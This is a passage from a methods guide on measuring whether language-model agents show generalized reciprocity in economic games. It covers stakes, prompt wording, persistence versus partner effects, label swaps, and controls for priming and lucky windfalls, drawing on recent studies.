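Changing the cost relative to the benefit changes how attractive it is to help, but multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't. A player who would pay 4 tokens to give somebody 8 faces the same decision with 40 and 80 if each token is worth a tenth as much, and standard game theory predicts the same choice. Han and colleagues tested this with ten sets of payoffs, from one hundredth of the original values to a thousand times as large.

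| Model | Lowest cooperation (multiplier) | Highest cooperation (multiplier) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (0.25) | 45.2% (1) | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% (100) | 49.4% (0.1) | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (1,000) | 87.2% (0.25) | 19.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (0.01) | 68.0% (5) | 24.3 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (0.01) | 91.0% (2) | 63.6 points |

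Much of the change occurred at or below the original values, so whole numbers are a sensible default, but they don't guarantee stability. With English prompts, Grok cooperated 100 percent of the time at multipliers of 10 and 1,000, but only 72 percent at 100. In four of the five models, the opening move varied more with the stakes than later moves did, although part of that difference may be noise because there were fewer opening moves. The stakes may still affect this test, because B's choice about C is also an opening move.

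These shifts don't automatically bias a carry-over effect, because helped and refused agents see the same stakes. But the effect of a treatment may itself depend on the stakes, as Han and colleagues found with their personality instructions. When no payoff was greater than 1, telling Claude Haiku to be cooperative instead of selfish lowered its cooperation by 22 points. At larger stakes, the same instruction raised it by 21 points. A researcher who tried only one set of payoffs would have missed this reversal, and the effect of A's help could be just as sensitive to the stakes.

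The prompt's language also matters. At the original payoffs, Claude Haiku cooperated 26 percent of the time in Vietnamese and 69 percent in Chinese. The comparison is flawed, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximize its reward. Translation easily introduces small errors like this, so it helps to have a second person translate each prompt back into the original language before the experiment starts.

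Experimenters also need to control whether the prompt asks the agent to reason before it answers. In one of Liu and colleagues' games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 percent of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9 percent when it had to reason first. Experimenters also need a rule for answers that fit neither option. Han and colleagues counted them as defection after three failed attempts, while Hishiki and colleagues counted them as cooperation. Neither rule does much harm if such answers are rare, but if refused agents produce more of them, either rule can create or hide a carry-over effect. It is better to exclude these answers from the cooperation rates and report their number in each treatment.

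A reasonable design might use three levels of stakes, four wordings and two languages, which makes 24 versions of the prompt, each run with all three treatments. Researchers should then calculate the carry-over effect within each version and report it separately for each model, because averaging across models can hide how much individual models vary. In Han and colleagues' data, cooperation averaged over the five models varied by only 15 points across the stakes, but by 25 points for a typical single model, because some models became more cooperative at the same stakes where others became less so.

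If help raises giving by 15 points on average, it matters whether giving rises in 22 of the 24 versions or in 13. Testing this many versions is affordable. Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 for 40,000 decisions by a single model, although models that reason at length would cost more.

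## Testing whether the agent is copying earlier moves

B makes no moves in the one-way game, so it has none of its own to repeat later, but it can still copy A's. After a two-way game, B may be repeating its own moves or A's.

Agent B may repeat its own earlier moves or copy those of its partner, A, and each possibility needs a different control. The experimenter detects repetition by varying B's earlier moves independently of A's, and copying by changing what the moves are called or what they do.

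### Separating B's last move from A's

Write the last round as two letters, B's own move first, with C for cooperating and D for defecting. CD then means that B cooperated and A defected. (Since C now stands for a move, the third player is simply "the new partner" in this section.) Let p(CD) be the probability that B cooperates next after CD, and likewise for CC, DC and DD. Han and colleagues combine the four probabilities into three contrasts:

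partner effect = ½[p(CC) − p(CD)] + ½[p(DC) − p(DD)]

persistence effect = ½[p(CC) − p(DC)] + ½[p(CD) − p(DD)]

interaction = ½[p(CC) − p(CD)] − ½[p(DC) − p(DD)]

The partner effect averages two brackets, each of which changes A's move and holds B's fixed. The persistence effect instead changes B's move and holds A's fixed. The interaction shows whether A's move matters more after B cooperated than after B defected.

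Tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move, has a partner effect of 1, and its persistence effect and interaction are both zero. An agent that always repeats its own last move has a persistence effect of 1. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, so it cooperates only after mutual cooperation (CC) or mutual defection (DD) and has an interaction of 1. An agent that always cooperates has a value of zero for all three.

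Han and colleagues warn against a shortcut, p(CD) − p(DC), which they say researchers often mistake for a measure of reciprocity. Subtracting the partner effect from the persistence effect shows what it really measures:

½[p(CC) − p(DC) + p(CD) − p(DD)] − ½[p(CC) − p(CD) + p(DC) − p(DD)] = p(CD) − p(DC)

The terms for CC and DD cancel and the other two double, so the shortcut equals persistence minus reciprocity. This happens because going from DC to CD changes both players' moves in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reciprocity effect of 24 points, but its persistence effect is slightly larger, so the two nearly cancel and it scores only 4.5 points on the shortcut. That score alone would suggest that the agent hardly responds to its partner.

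| Model | Partner effect | Persistence effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 points | 28.8 points | 17.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 | 27.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 57.3 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | 74.9 | −8.5 |

Persistence exceeded the partner effect in all five models. For Claude, one of the 95 percent intervals for the difference barely excludes zero, running from 0.1 to 9.2 points.

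The instructions to be cooperative or selfish could have produced much of Qwen's persistence. Suppose an agent ignored the history and cooperated at random at Qwen's two rates, 7.2 percent under one instruction and 79.8 percent under the other. Most of its cooperative moves would come from the 79.8 percent group, so it would cooperate 74 percent of the time after cooperating and 20 percent of the time after defecting, a persistence effect of about 54 points. The same calculation gives only about 4 points for Claude, whose two rates were much closer together.

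All of these figures come from games with one continuing partner. An agent has good reasons to keep cooperating with a partner who cooperates, and those reasons don't apply to a stranger. The table shows that persistence can be large enough to matter, but not how much of it would continue with a new partner.

### A large effect from a partner who has none

Suppose B repeats its own last move, whoever it is playing with. Its games with A ended in mutual cooperation 45 percent of the time, mutual defection 45 percent, and each of the two mixed outcomes 5 percent.

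| Last round with A | Share in natural play | Share in a balanced script | What B does for the new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 45% | 25% | helps |
| CD | 5% | 25% | helps |
| DC | 5% | 25% | refuses |
| DD | 45% | 25% | refuses |

In natural play, A cooperates in half of the games (CC and DC). B helps the new partner after 90 percent of those games and after 10 percent of the games in which A defects. The measured carry-over effect is 80 percentage points, even though A's moves don't affect how B treats the new partner. If the experimenter makes all four outcomes equally common, B helps 50 percent of the time after either move by A, and the effect is zero.

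When the interaction is zero, a formula covers every case of this kind:

carry-over effect = partner effect + persistence effect × [P(B cooperated | A cooperated) − P(B cooperated | A defected)]

The bracketed term measures how closely B's moves with A followed A's moves. Here it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the persistence effect is 1. A balanced script makes the bracketed term zero, so persistence contributes nothing, however strong it is.

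Researchers who have only natural play can still estimate the four probabilities separately, but they will have little data on CD and DC. In 1,000 games like those above, each would occur about 50 times. Han and colleagues dropped any setting in which one of the four outcomes occurred fewer than thirty times, which left 212 of 250 settings. Separating the outcomes corrects only for the last round, so differences between agents that persist throughout the game, such as Qwen's instructions, still affect the estimate.

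### Writing the history in advance

A scripted history solves both problems, because the experimenter chooses both players' moves. For the two-way game, Stage 1 of the specimen could read:

> Stage 1. You started with 10 tokens. You and Player K could each pay 4 tokens so that the other received 8, or keep them. You both chose at the same time. You paid. Player K paid. You now have 14 tokens.

The experimenter then writes the other three combinations of paying and keeping. B has to start with 10 tokens for CC, 18 for CD, 6 for DC and 14 for DD to end with 14 every time. A final total of 10 would be too low, because B would start the DC version with 2 tokens, too few to pay. Player R should now start with 8 tokens so that the gap between the two players is again the same size whatever B does.

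Estimating the partner effect with the same precision takes no more runs with four histories than with two. With 200 runs of each history and rates of helping near 50 percent, the standard error is about 3.5 points, the same as when comparing 400 runs after help with 400 after refusal. The same runs can also be used to estimate the persistence effect.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used scripts of this kind for a continuing partner in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They told each model what it and the other agent had chosen in the previous round, asked for its next move, and repeated this 50 times for each of the four outcomes. The last three columns follow from the other four.

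| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Partner effect | Persistence effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50 points | −50 points | 50 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 30 | 28 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 27 | −27 | 73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | 58 | −14 | 16 |

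(Three of GPT-5's rates rest on the description of its play as lying between two textbook strategies, which agree except after DC.)

The partner effect is at least as large as the persistence effect in every model, the opposite of what Han and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models and differed in nearly every other way. Pal, Mallela and colleagues gave no instructions about personality, showed one round instead of a growing record, and used settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic. Fifty repeats at such settings provide little evidence of how the answers would change with a slightly different prompt.

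GPT-4o's row also shows that a persistence effect need not come from habit. GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and this rule alone produces a persistence effect of 50 points. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after being exploited, which produces an effect of −50 points. Reporting all four probabilities along with the contrasts is therefore better.

The experimenter must also decide whether to put B's scripted moves in the instructions, as in the text above, or in B's own earlier replies, as if B had just made them. Persistence is likely to be stronger when the moves are in B's own replies, because that is where Wan and colleagues found the attention pattern associated with self-imitation. In their tasks, replacing old messages with a summary helped Qwen3-8B about as much as clearing them (average scores of 68.8 and 68.9), and they attribute most of the benefit of summaries to weaker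 self-imitation rather than to what the summaries contained. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) similarly found that, in reasoning tasks, models' final answers mostly stuck closely to their previous response, equally so whether the earlier work was good or bad. An agent may therefore repeat a scripted refusal as readily as a scripted gift. If the aim is to predict what a deployed agent will do, the script should use the format that agent will see.

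Scripts can include moves that an agent would never have made. When shown a single round, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual cooperation, so a script in which it betrays a generous partner is out of character, and we may learn little about normal use from its response. Longer scripts make this worse, since giving five times in a row to someone who never gives anything back looks either extremely generous or foolish. But a single round may be too short. When Pal, Mallela and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 two rounds, it defected even after mutual cooperation if it had been exploited in the round before.

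One compromise is to let the agents play normally and rewrite only the last round. In one experiment in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) kept the real earlier rounds, fixed the agent's own last move, and set its partner's last move to one option or the other. Because the agent's move never varied, its effect could not be confused with the effect of the partner's move. However, this design can't measure persistence, which would require varying the agent's move too.

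### Checking published reciprocity scores

Many studies report a simpler score:

P(B cooperates | partner cooperated) − P(B cooperates | partner defected)

This score is correct if the agent ignores its own last move. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls it the "degree of reciprocity", and it is correct there by definition because the strategies in that model respond only to the partner. A language model may also respond to its own last move, so the reader has to check what determined the partner's moves.

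An agent that tends to repeat its own moves can appear to reciprocate if its partner reacts to those moves. Suppose an agent ignores its partner, repeats its own last move 90 percent of the time, and plays against tit-for-tat. The partner's last move copies the agent's move from the round before. The agent's next move matches that earlier move if the agent repeats itself twice or switches twice, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The agent therefore cooperates 82 percent of the time after the partner cooperates and 18 percent of the time after the partner defects, for a score of 64 points. The same agent would score −64 against a partner that does the opposite of the agent's last move.

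*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* pools many kinds of opponents, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger (which never forgives a defection), unconditional cooperators and defectors, a "mirror", an "anti-mirror" and, for some models, other language models. Its scores therefore mix the partner effect with persistence in unknown proportions. Persistence alone can't explain Claude Opus 4.6's 88-point score, though, because the model opened with cooperation in 99 to 100 percent of games and would have kept cooperating with everyone if it had only repeated itself. Something its partners did must have made it defect, but it is unclear how much of the 88 points is an immediate response to the partner's last move.

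Llama 3.3 70B is more puzzling. In the pooled data, it cooperated 14.3 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2 percent after its opponent defected, which the paper calls "anti-reciprocal". With scripted histories, however, it had the largest partner effect of the five models, at 58 points. Persistence combined with opponents that react could explain part of the disagreement. The response format could also explain some of it, because the scripted experiment required a single-character answer and the pooled one collected written reasoning. In one of Liu and colleagues' games, this model almost stopped cooperating when it had to reason first.

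*CoopEval* also breaks down each model's actions by what its co-player did in the previous round. The co-players are agents that can react, so the same caution applies.

Random opponents avoid the problem because their last move doesn't depend on the agent's earlier moves, so the simple score is an unbiased estimate of the agent's response to that last move. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), models played against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used five scripted opponents, one of which cooperated at random half the time.

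Opponents that always cooperate or always defect have the advantage of not reacting to the agent, but they are less suitable for this test because each makes the same move in every round. An agent that responds once to a defector and then keeps defecting out of habit will look as if it were responding every time.

### Agents that switch instead of repeating

Persistence can be negative, as it was for Llama 4 on one rewired network. Lorè and colleagues found far more extreme cases among small models. They had each of four open models play ten-round games against a copy of itself. Without messages between the players, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move between rounds 94.4 percent of the time, averaged over four games, and Granite 3.3 8B 91.7 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 85.2 percent for Qwen and 95.2 percent for Granite, compared with 44.0 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 52.3 percent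 for Falcon 3 7B.

Random choice can't explain why successive moves differ more than 90 percent of the time. If an agent cooperates with probability *p* in every round, two successive moves differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A preference for one label can't explain it either, because that would produce repetition.

Reciprocity doesn't explain the alternating moves either. In Harmony, one of the games, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both Qwen agents still alternated throughout in 591 of 600 games, and in 73 percent of those they made the same move as each other every round. Two tit-for-tat players could not produce this pattern, because they would repeat the same move forever if they opened with it together, and would always make opposite moves if they opened differently. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may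 avoid their most recent action, but they did not vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds, which would have tested this.

An agent that alternates its moves can appear to help less because it was helped. In the 45/45/5/5 example, an agent that always does the opposite of its last move helps the new partner 10 percent of the time after A cooperated and 90 percent of the time after A defected, so the carry-over effect is −80 points. Alternation can also hide a real positive response to being helped. If the partner effect is 20 points and the persistence effect is −50, the carry-over effect is 20 − 50 × 0.8 = −20 points, and a researcher who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that being helped made the agent less likely to help the next partner.

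Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all hundred rounds of Gao and Raffo's experiment, so alternation shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of these models. They told the model that it was a human decision-maker and described the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow", either of which might discourage switching.

Other text in the context also affects switching. When the players in Lorè and colleagues' games exchanged a one-sentence message before each move, average switching fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Even irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", changed the switching implied by Qwen's action probabilities. It fell by 7 points when the prompt presented the sentences as unrelated text and rose by 8 when the prompt presented them as a message from the partner. A thank-you note that appears only in the cooperative histories could therefore change how likely B is to repeat its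 own last move, for reasons unrelated to gratitude.

Scripts should also vary in length. An alternating agent that cooperates in round five would have defected in round six, so if every test stops after the same number of rounds, researchers can mistake the alternation for a response to earlier moves.

### Swapping the labels

Even with a balanced script, B may be copying A's moves. This is plausible because transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same continuation will follow.

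Changing the labels when the partner changes makes copying visible. The experiment replaces the words for paying and keeping with neutral letters, and each letter's meaning depends on the stage:

> Stage 1. Player K could choose J, which costs Player K 4 tokens and gives you 8, or F, which changes nothing. Player K chose J.
>
> Stage 2. You can choose F, which costs you 4 tokens and gives Player R 8, or J, which changes nothing.

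An agent that copies K's letter now keeps its tokens because K was generous. An agent that responds to the help has to choose the other letter. Running the test with both the same labels and swapped labels gives an estimate of each influence:

copying = ½(carry-over with the same labels − carry-over with swapped labels)

everything else = ½(carry-over with the same labels + carry-over with swapped labels)

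Suppose the carry-over effect is 30 points with the same labels and −10 with swapped labels. Copying then accounts for 20 points, and reciprocity and the other explanations account for the remaining 10.

Using two new letters in Stage 2, such as Q and X, provides a check because B then has no earlier letter to copy. The carry-over effect should be about 10 points in this example. If it is close to 30, the cause is probably confusion from the swap itself rather than copying. B may have learned in Stage 1 that J means help, then chosen J in Stage 2 to be kind. This mistake produces the same choices as copying, so it is worth asking a duplicate of the agent, just before the decision, which letter gives Player R more tokens.

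Randomizing labels only between trials doesn't stop an agent from copying earlier moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* draws each trial's labels from six pairs of letters and shuffles the order of the options, which prevents a preference for one letter from affecting the averages. But within a trial, the same letter means cooperation for both players throughout, so an agent can still copy it. Experimenters should randomize both which letters appear and whether their meanings stay fixed within a trial.

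In the two-way game, swapping the labels shows whether B is repeating a letter or continuing to help. If B chose J to help K and chooses J again when J means keeping its tokens, it is repeating the letter. If B switches to F to keep helping, its behavior is closer to a disposition than to a copied move.

### Making the next helpful act a different one

The act has the same structure under new labels. K gave up tokens so that B received more, and B can now do the same for Player R. A model could copy this pattern without copying any particular word. The capuchins that passed on whatever outcome they had received may have been doing something similar.

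One solution is to make doing nothing the helpful choice:

> Stage 2. You have 10 tokens and Player R has 16. You can TAKE, which removes 8 tokens from Player R and adds 4 to yours, or LEAVE everything as it is.

If B leaves the tokens alone, it gives up 4 tokens and saves Player R 8, so the cost and benefit are the same as in the original specimen. Every final amount is 4 tokens higher than in the original, and the gap between the players is still 6 whatever B does. But K helped by acting, whereas B can now help only by not taking the tokens. An agent that copies the form of K's behaviour would take the tokens more often after K paid than after K did nothing, which gives a negative carry-over effect. Under generalized reciprocity, B would leave Player R's tokens alone more often after K helped.

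The take-or-leave game still involves tokens on both sides. A more demanding version changes what the new partner gets, for example by letting B give up one of its turns so that Player R gets an extra one. The rats that groomed in return for food passed a test of this kind, but with a familiar partner. Turns are harder to compare with tokens, so the experimenter needs a new pilot to find a version in which B helps only some of the time.

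A carry-over effect that persists when the act changes is strong evidence against copying. If the effect disappears, the result is less clear. B may have been copying, or it may have learned a narrow norm, such as "players here pay when asked", that doesn't apply to taking. Or it may not see leaving someone's tokens alone as help. Swapping the labels can separate copying from the other two explanations, because a norm about paying should hold whichever letter stands for paying.

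### Showing moves that help nobody

The most direct test for copying keeps A's move and removes the help:

> Stage 1. Player K could choose J or F. Neither choice changes anyone's tokens. Player K chose J.

In Stage 2, J again means paying 4 tokens so that Player R receives 8. K has done nothing for B, so B has nothing to reciprocate. If B chooses J more often after K chooses J than after K chooses F, B is copying the letter or treating K's choice as a hint about the right answer. The experimenter should choose K's letter at random and let J stand for helping in half of the runs.

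This difference should be similar to the amount of copying estimated by swapping labels. If it is much smaller, the agent may copy moves only when they have consequences, and the label swap gives the better estimate of copying in a real game.

In a variant, K pays 4 tokens and the tokens vanish. B reads that K paid, with the same verb and the same cost as in the specimen, but B gains nothing. If B gives more after this than after K kept the tokens, that would suggest that B copies the act of paying or takes it as a sign of how players here behave.

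| Change to the test | If B copies A's moves | If B responds to being helped |
|---|---|---|
| Letters swap meanings for the new partner | the carry-over effect becomes negative | it stays positive |
| Stage 2 uses new letters | it disappears | it stays positive |
| Helping means leaving tokens alone | it disappears or becomes negative | it stays positive, perhaps smaller |
| A's letter helped nobody | B still chooses that letter more often | A's letter makes no difference |

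An agent can both copy earlier moves and reciprocate, so the size of each effect matters more than its sign. For example, an agent with 20 points of copying and 25 points of reciprocity would still have a positive carry-over effect of 5 points with swapped letters, and anyone who looked only at the sign would miss the copying.

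## Testing for mood-like priming, windfalls and learned norms

If an agent still helps a new partner after the labels swap and the helpful act changes, it is doing more than copying its earlier partner's move, but it may not be reciprocating. When Player K gives the agent 8 tokens, the gift is also good news, a gain in money, and a hint about how players in this session treat each other. Any of these could make the agent more willing to help Player R, and all of them can occur without K's help. An experimenter therefore has to supply each one separately and measure how much the agent's giving changes.

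### Priming in public goods games

Priming means influencing a choice with material that changes neither the options nor the payoffs. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai et al., 2025) tested it on GPT-4o-mini agents. Four agents with $20 each chose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each dollar contributed returned 40 cents to every agent, so contributing helped the others but lost the contributor money.

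In each of ten four-agent games, two agents had three sentences about unity in their private instructions, with phrases such as "caring for each other". The other two had sentences about self-interest, such as "I want to profit". Agents with the unity sentences contributed about 65 percent of their money, and those with the self-interest sentences contributed about 30 percent. In the paper's other experiments, agents with $20 and no priming contributed 35 to 39 percent when the other agents could not hear their contributions, so the unity sentences probably caused most of the gap by raising contributions.

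A few words can evidently change an agent's generosity a great deal, but this isn't clear evidence of a mood-like effect. "Caring for each other" is pleasant to read, but it also suggests how to behave in the game. The unity sentences also always went to the agents named Alice and Bob, who took their turns before Casey and David, so names and turn order may have contributed to the gap.

The name of the game had a similar effect. Over five rounds, contributions fell from 75 to 55 percent among agents who believed they were playing the "Teamwork Game" and rose from 30 to 45 percent among those playing the "Taxation Game". Sreedhar and colleagues compare this with how priming fades in people. But all four agents were also told the payoffs after each round, so they could learn what the group was contributing and stop relying on the name. Since such effects can fade during play, a control text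 should appear at the same point in the context as the help it replaces.

### Pictures that have nothing to do with the game

In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) showed six models pictures before they played a prisoner's dilemma. Thirty pictures showed kindness or helpfulness, and thirty showed aggression or selfishness. Each model made 200 decisions per picture. GPT-4o cooperated at least 98 percent of the time after either kind of picture, and the other five models responded as follows.

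| Cooperation | No picture | Kind pictures | Selfish pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14% | 21% | 21% |

Kind pictures lowered Pixtral's cooperation by 26 points compared with no picture, and selfish pictures lowered it by 10 points more. Without the no-picture column, that 10-point difference could look like a benefit of seeing kindness. Llama's cooperation rose by the same amount whatever the picture showed. Adding any material to the context can change a model's choices, so a test needs neutral material as well as pleasant and unpleasant material.

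Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap between kind and selfish pictures from about 8 points to 2 for Qwen and from 9 to less than 1 for Pixtral. Experiments on models' internal representations show that reasoning does not always have this effect.

### Emotions assigned in the prompt

Many researchers study emotion by telling a model that it is happy or angry. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) calls this emotion prompting and distinguishes it from emotion steering, which changes the model's internal representations.

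Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *EAI*, prompted eleven models of the GPT-4 generation with five emotions before economic games. With English prompts, anger reduced giving in the dictator game in nine of the eleven models. Happiness raised giving in six models and lowered it in four, while sadness raised it in six and lowered it in five. But in the prisoner's dilemma, happiness consistently increased cooperation. Researchers therefore can't assume that pleasant content makes a model more generous and unpleasant content makes it less so.

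*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that sadness made the model Qwen3-4B give more in the dictator game, as it does in some experiments with people. Prompted emotions often had extreme effects. When the prompt assigned fear, the model almost never chose a gamble over a sure amount, even when the gamble was worth far more on average.

Judging by its written reasoning, the model usually stayed calm and treated the emotion as a premise, which may explain the result. In the paper's illustration, it turns down a good gamble because the user wants it to show fear. Emotion prompts may therefore measure how well a model plays a role. K's gift doesn't assign the agent a role, so a control for mood-like priming shouldn't tell the agent how it feels.

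### Emotion concepts inside the model

Researchers can also look for emotion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which they could measure in the model's activations on other text or add to its activations to steer it.

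They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that chose an activity half the time would choose it 77 percent of the time after the "blissful" change and 15 percent after the "hostile" one. The vectors therefore influence stated preferences as well as tone. But the researchers steered the model only on the words describing particular activities, which is different from a general shift caused by an earlier event.

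Another of their experiments is closer to a change of partner. In two versions of a message, a user wrote that things in their marriage had been either "really good" or "really hard", then described an anniversary party in identical words. The versions continued to differ along the "happy" direction throughout the identical text, and the difference was large just before the model's reply. An earlier good event can therefore affect how a model processes later text that doesn't mention it, which is what mood-like priming requires.

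Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current text, and the model could use earlier text when needed. The researchers stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. A mood-like effect does not require a feeling or a lasting state if the good news is still in the context.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, used emotion vectors to steer small models in seven kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. They also tested random vectors, which represent no emotion. When the smallest Qwen2.5 model reasoned step by step, emotion vectors moved its choices by an average of 37.6 percent of the possible range, and random vectors moved them by 38.4 percent. But emotion vectors produced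 a larger net shift in the direction that research on people predicts, 6.1 percent of the range compared with 0.8 percent for random vectors.

Any vector would have caused most of that movement, since random vectors moved choices about as far as emotion vectors in all 23 models compared. A change in a model's choices under an emotional influence is therefore weak evidence that emotion caused it. Reasoning made 18 of the 23 models more sensitive to emotion vectors, the opposite of what Ong found with pictures, so an experimenter should test mood-like priming with the same reasoning settings as the main experiment.

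### An equal gift from chance

The specimen prompt leaves the agent with 10 tokens whether or not K helped, so being richer can't explain a carry-over effect. The helped agent has just gained 8 tokens, however, and it may respond to the gain. A lottery provides the same gain without a helper:

> You start Stage 1 with 2 tokens. A random draw will give you 8 tokens or nothing, with equal chances. No player chooses the result or pays for it. The draw gave you 8 tokens, so you now have 10.

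An agent that loses the draw starts with 10 tokens and keeps them. The comparison is then:

effect of luck = P(agent helps R | won) − P(agent helps R | lost)

part that luck doesn't explain = carry-over effect − effect of luck

Comparing K's help with a win and K's refusal with a loss is also useful, because an agent might treat a gift and a lucky draw alike but respond much more strongly to a refusal than to bad luck.

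Estimating the difference between two effects takes more data than estimating either effect alone. With 400 runs of each treatment, the standard error is about 3.5 points for one effect and 5 points for the difference between two, so a test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points.

An agent that wins a lottery might regard the people who set it up as generous, much as a caller who finds a dime might think that someone left it there on purpose. Including losers helps, because the organizers offered them the same chance. The experimenter can also ask a copy of the agent whether anyone chose to give it tokens. If many copies credit the organizers, the measured effect of luck includes some reciprocity, and subtracting that effect will understate reciprocity.

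### Help that the earlier partner had to give

A lottery removes K's sacrifice along with K's choice. To remove only the choice, the experimenter can let a random draw decide for K:

> Stage 1. You have 2 tokens. Your partner is Player K. A random draw decides whether Player K must pay 4 tokens so that you receive 8, or must keep them. Player K has no choice. The draw decided that Player K must pay. Player K paid 4 tokens and you received 8. You now have 10 tokens.

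In the other version, the agent starts with 10 tokens and the draw makes K keep the money. K's cost, the agent's gain and most of the wording are the same as when K chooses freely. Subtracting the carry-over effect of forced help from that of chosen help therefore measures how much K's choice mattered, as in Sun and colleagues' comparison between a person and a program.

K's choice to help is evidence of both goodwill toward the agent and how players here behave, while a forced payment is evidence of neither. If only chosen help has an effect, the agent could be reciprocating, learning a norm, or both.

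An agent might overlook the draw and treat the payment as a gift. Experimenters can check for this by asking a copy of the agent, "Who decided that K would pay?" If the agent understands that K had no choice and still helps R more, its behaviour meets Carter's definition of generalized reciprocity but not Stanca's.

### Watching one stranger help another

The agent can see the same helpful act without benefiting from it:

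> Stage 1. You have 10 tokens and no decision to make. Player K can pay 4 tokens so that Player M receives 8, or keep them. Player K cannot give you anything. Player K paid 4 tokens and Player M received 8. You still have 10 tokens.

In the other version, K keeps the tokens. The experimenter calculates how much K's choice changes the agent's giving to R, then subtracts this from the carry-over effect measured when K helped or refused the agent itself. An agent that copies the act, responds to pleasant content or learns a norm should behave much the same whether K helped it or helped M. A reciprocating agent should give more after K helped it than after K helped M.

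This comparison isn't possible in public goods games such as the ones Sreedhar and colleagues used. As Tsvetkova and Macy point out, group members also benefit from the generous acts they observe.

The subtraction can mislead if watching others help makes the agent less helpful, perhaps because its own help seems unnecessary, as Tsvetkova and Macy suggested for some of their participants. Suppose receiving K's help raises the agent's giving by 10 points, and watching K help someone else lowers it by 10. The difference is 20 points, twice the effect of being helped, so any report should give the two effects separately. The agent may also pay less attention to events that don't involve it, and asking it what K did can show whether it missed them.

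### Pleasant and unpleasant text

A passage about something else can test mood-like priming without any tokens changing hands. It should not mention helping, sharing or how people ought to behave, which rules out sentences like those about unity. For example:

- **Pleasant:** "Rain came at the right time, and the valley's apple harvest was the largest in years."
- **Unpleasant:** "Hail came at the wrong time, and the valley's apple harvest was the smallest in years."
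- **Neutral:** "Rain came at the usual time, and the valley's apple harvest was the same as last year's."

These passages replace Stage 1 in runs with no earlier partner, and another set of runs has no passage. The difference in giving between the pleasant and unpleasant passages estimates the mood-like effect. Comparing each with the neutral passage shows whether the pleasant one raised giving or the unpleasant one lowered it, and comparing the neutral passage with no passage shows the effect of adding any text.

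The experiment needs many passages on different subjects, because a thousand runs with one story would mainly show how the agent responds to that story. Ong's set of thirty pictures of each kind is a reasonable example to follow. The analysis should treat each passage, rather than each run, as one independent observation.

It is harder to match the passages to K's gift in strength. Even if a mild story about apples has no effect, the gift might have one because it is better news. With an open model, the researcher could measure how strongly each text activates directions such as "happy" and choose passages that match the gift. If the model is closed, the researcher can have separate copies of it rate how pleasant each text is.

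The agent shouldn't rate anything before its decision about R, because a mood check could create the effect it is supposed to measure. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), agents watched one player divide 30 points unfairly with another, and could then give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Agents punished more when they were asked to report their emotions first, and for three of the four models the increase was larger than in people. Human participants punished more after rating their emotions than after solving a maths problem on the same grid, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the effect, at least in people.

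### A later task with nobody to help

If K's help causes a general shift in the agent's choices, the shift may also appear when no one can benefit. The experimenter copies the context just before Stage 2 and gives the copy a different task:

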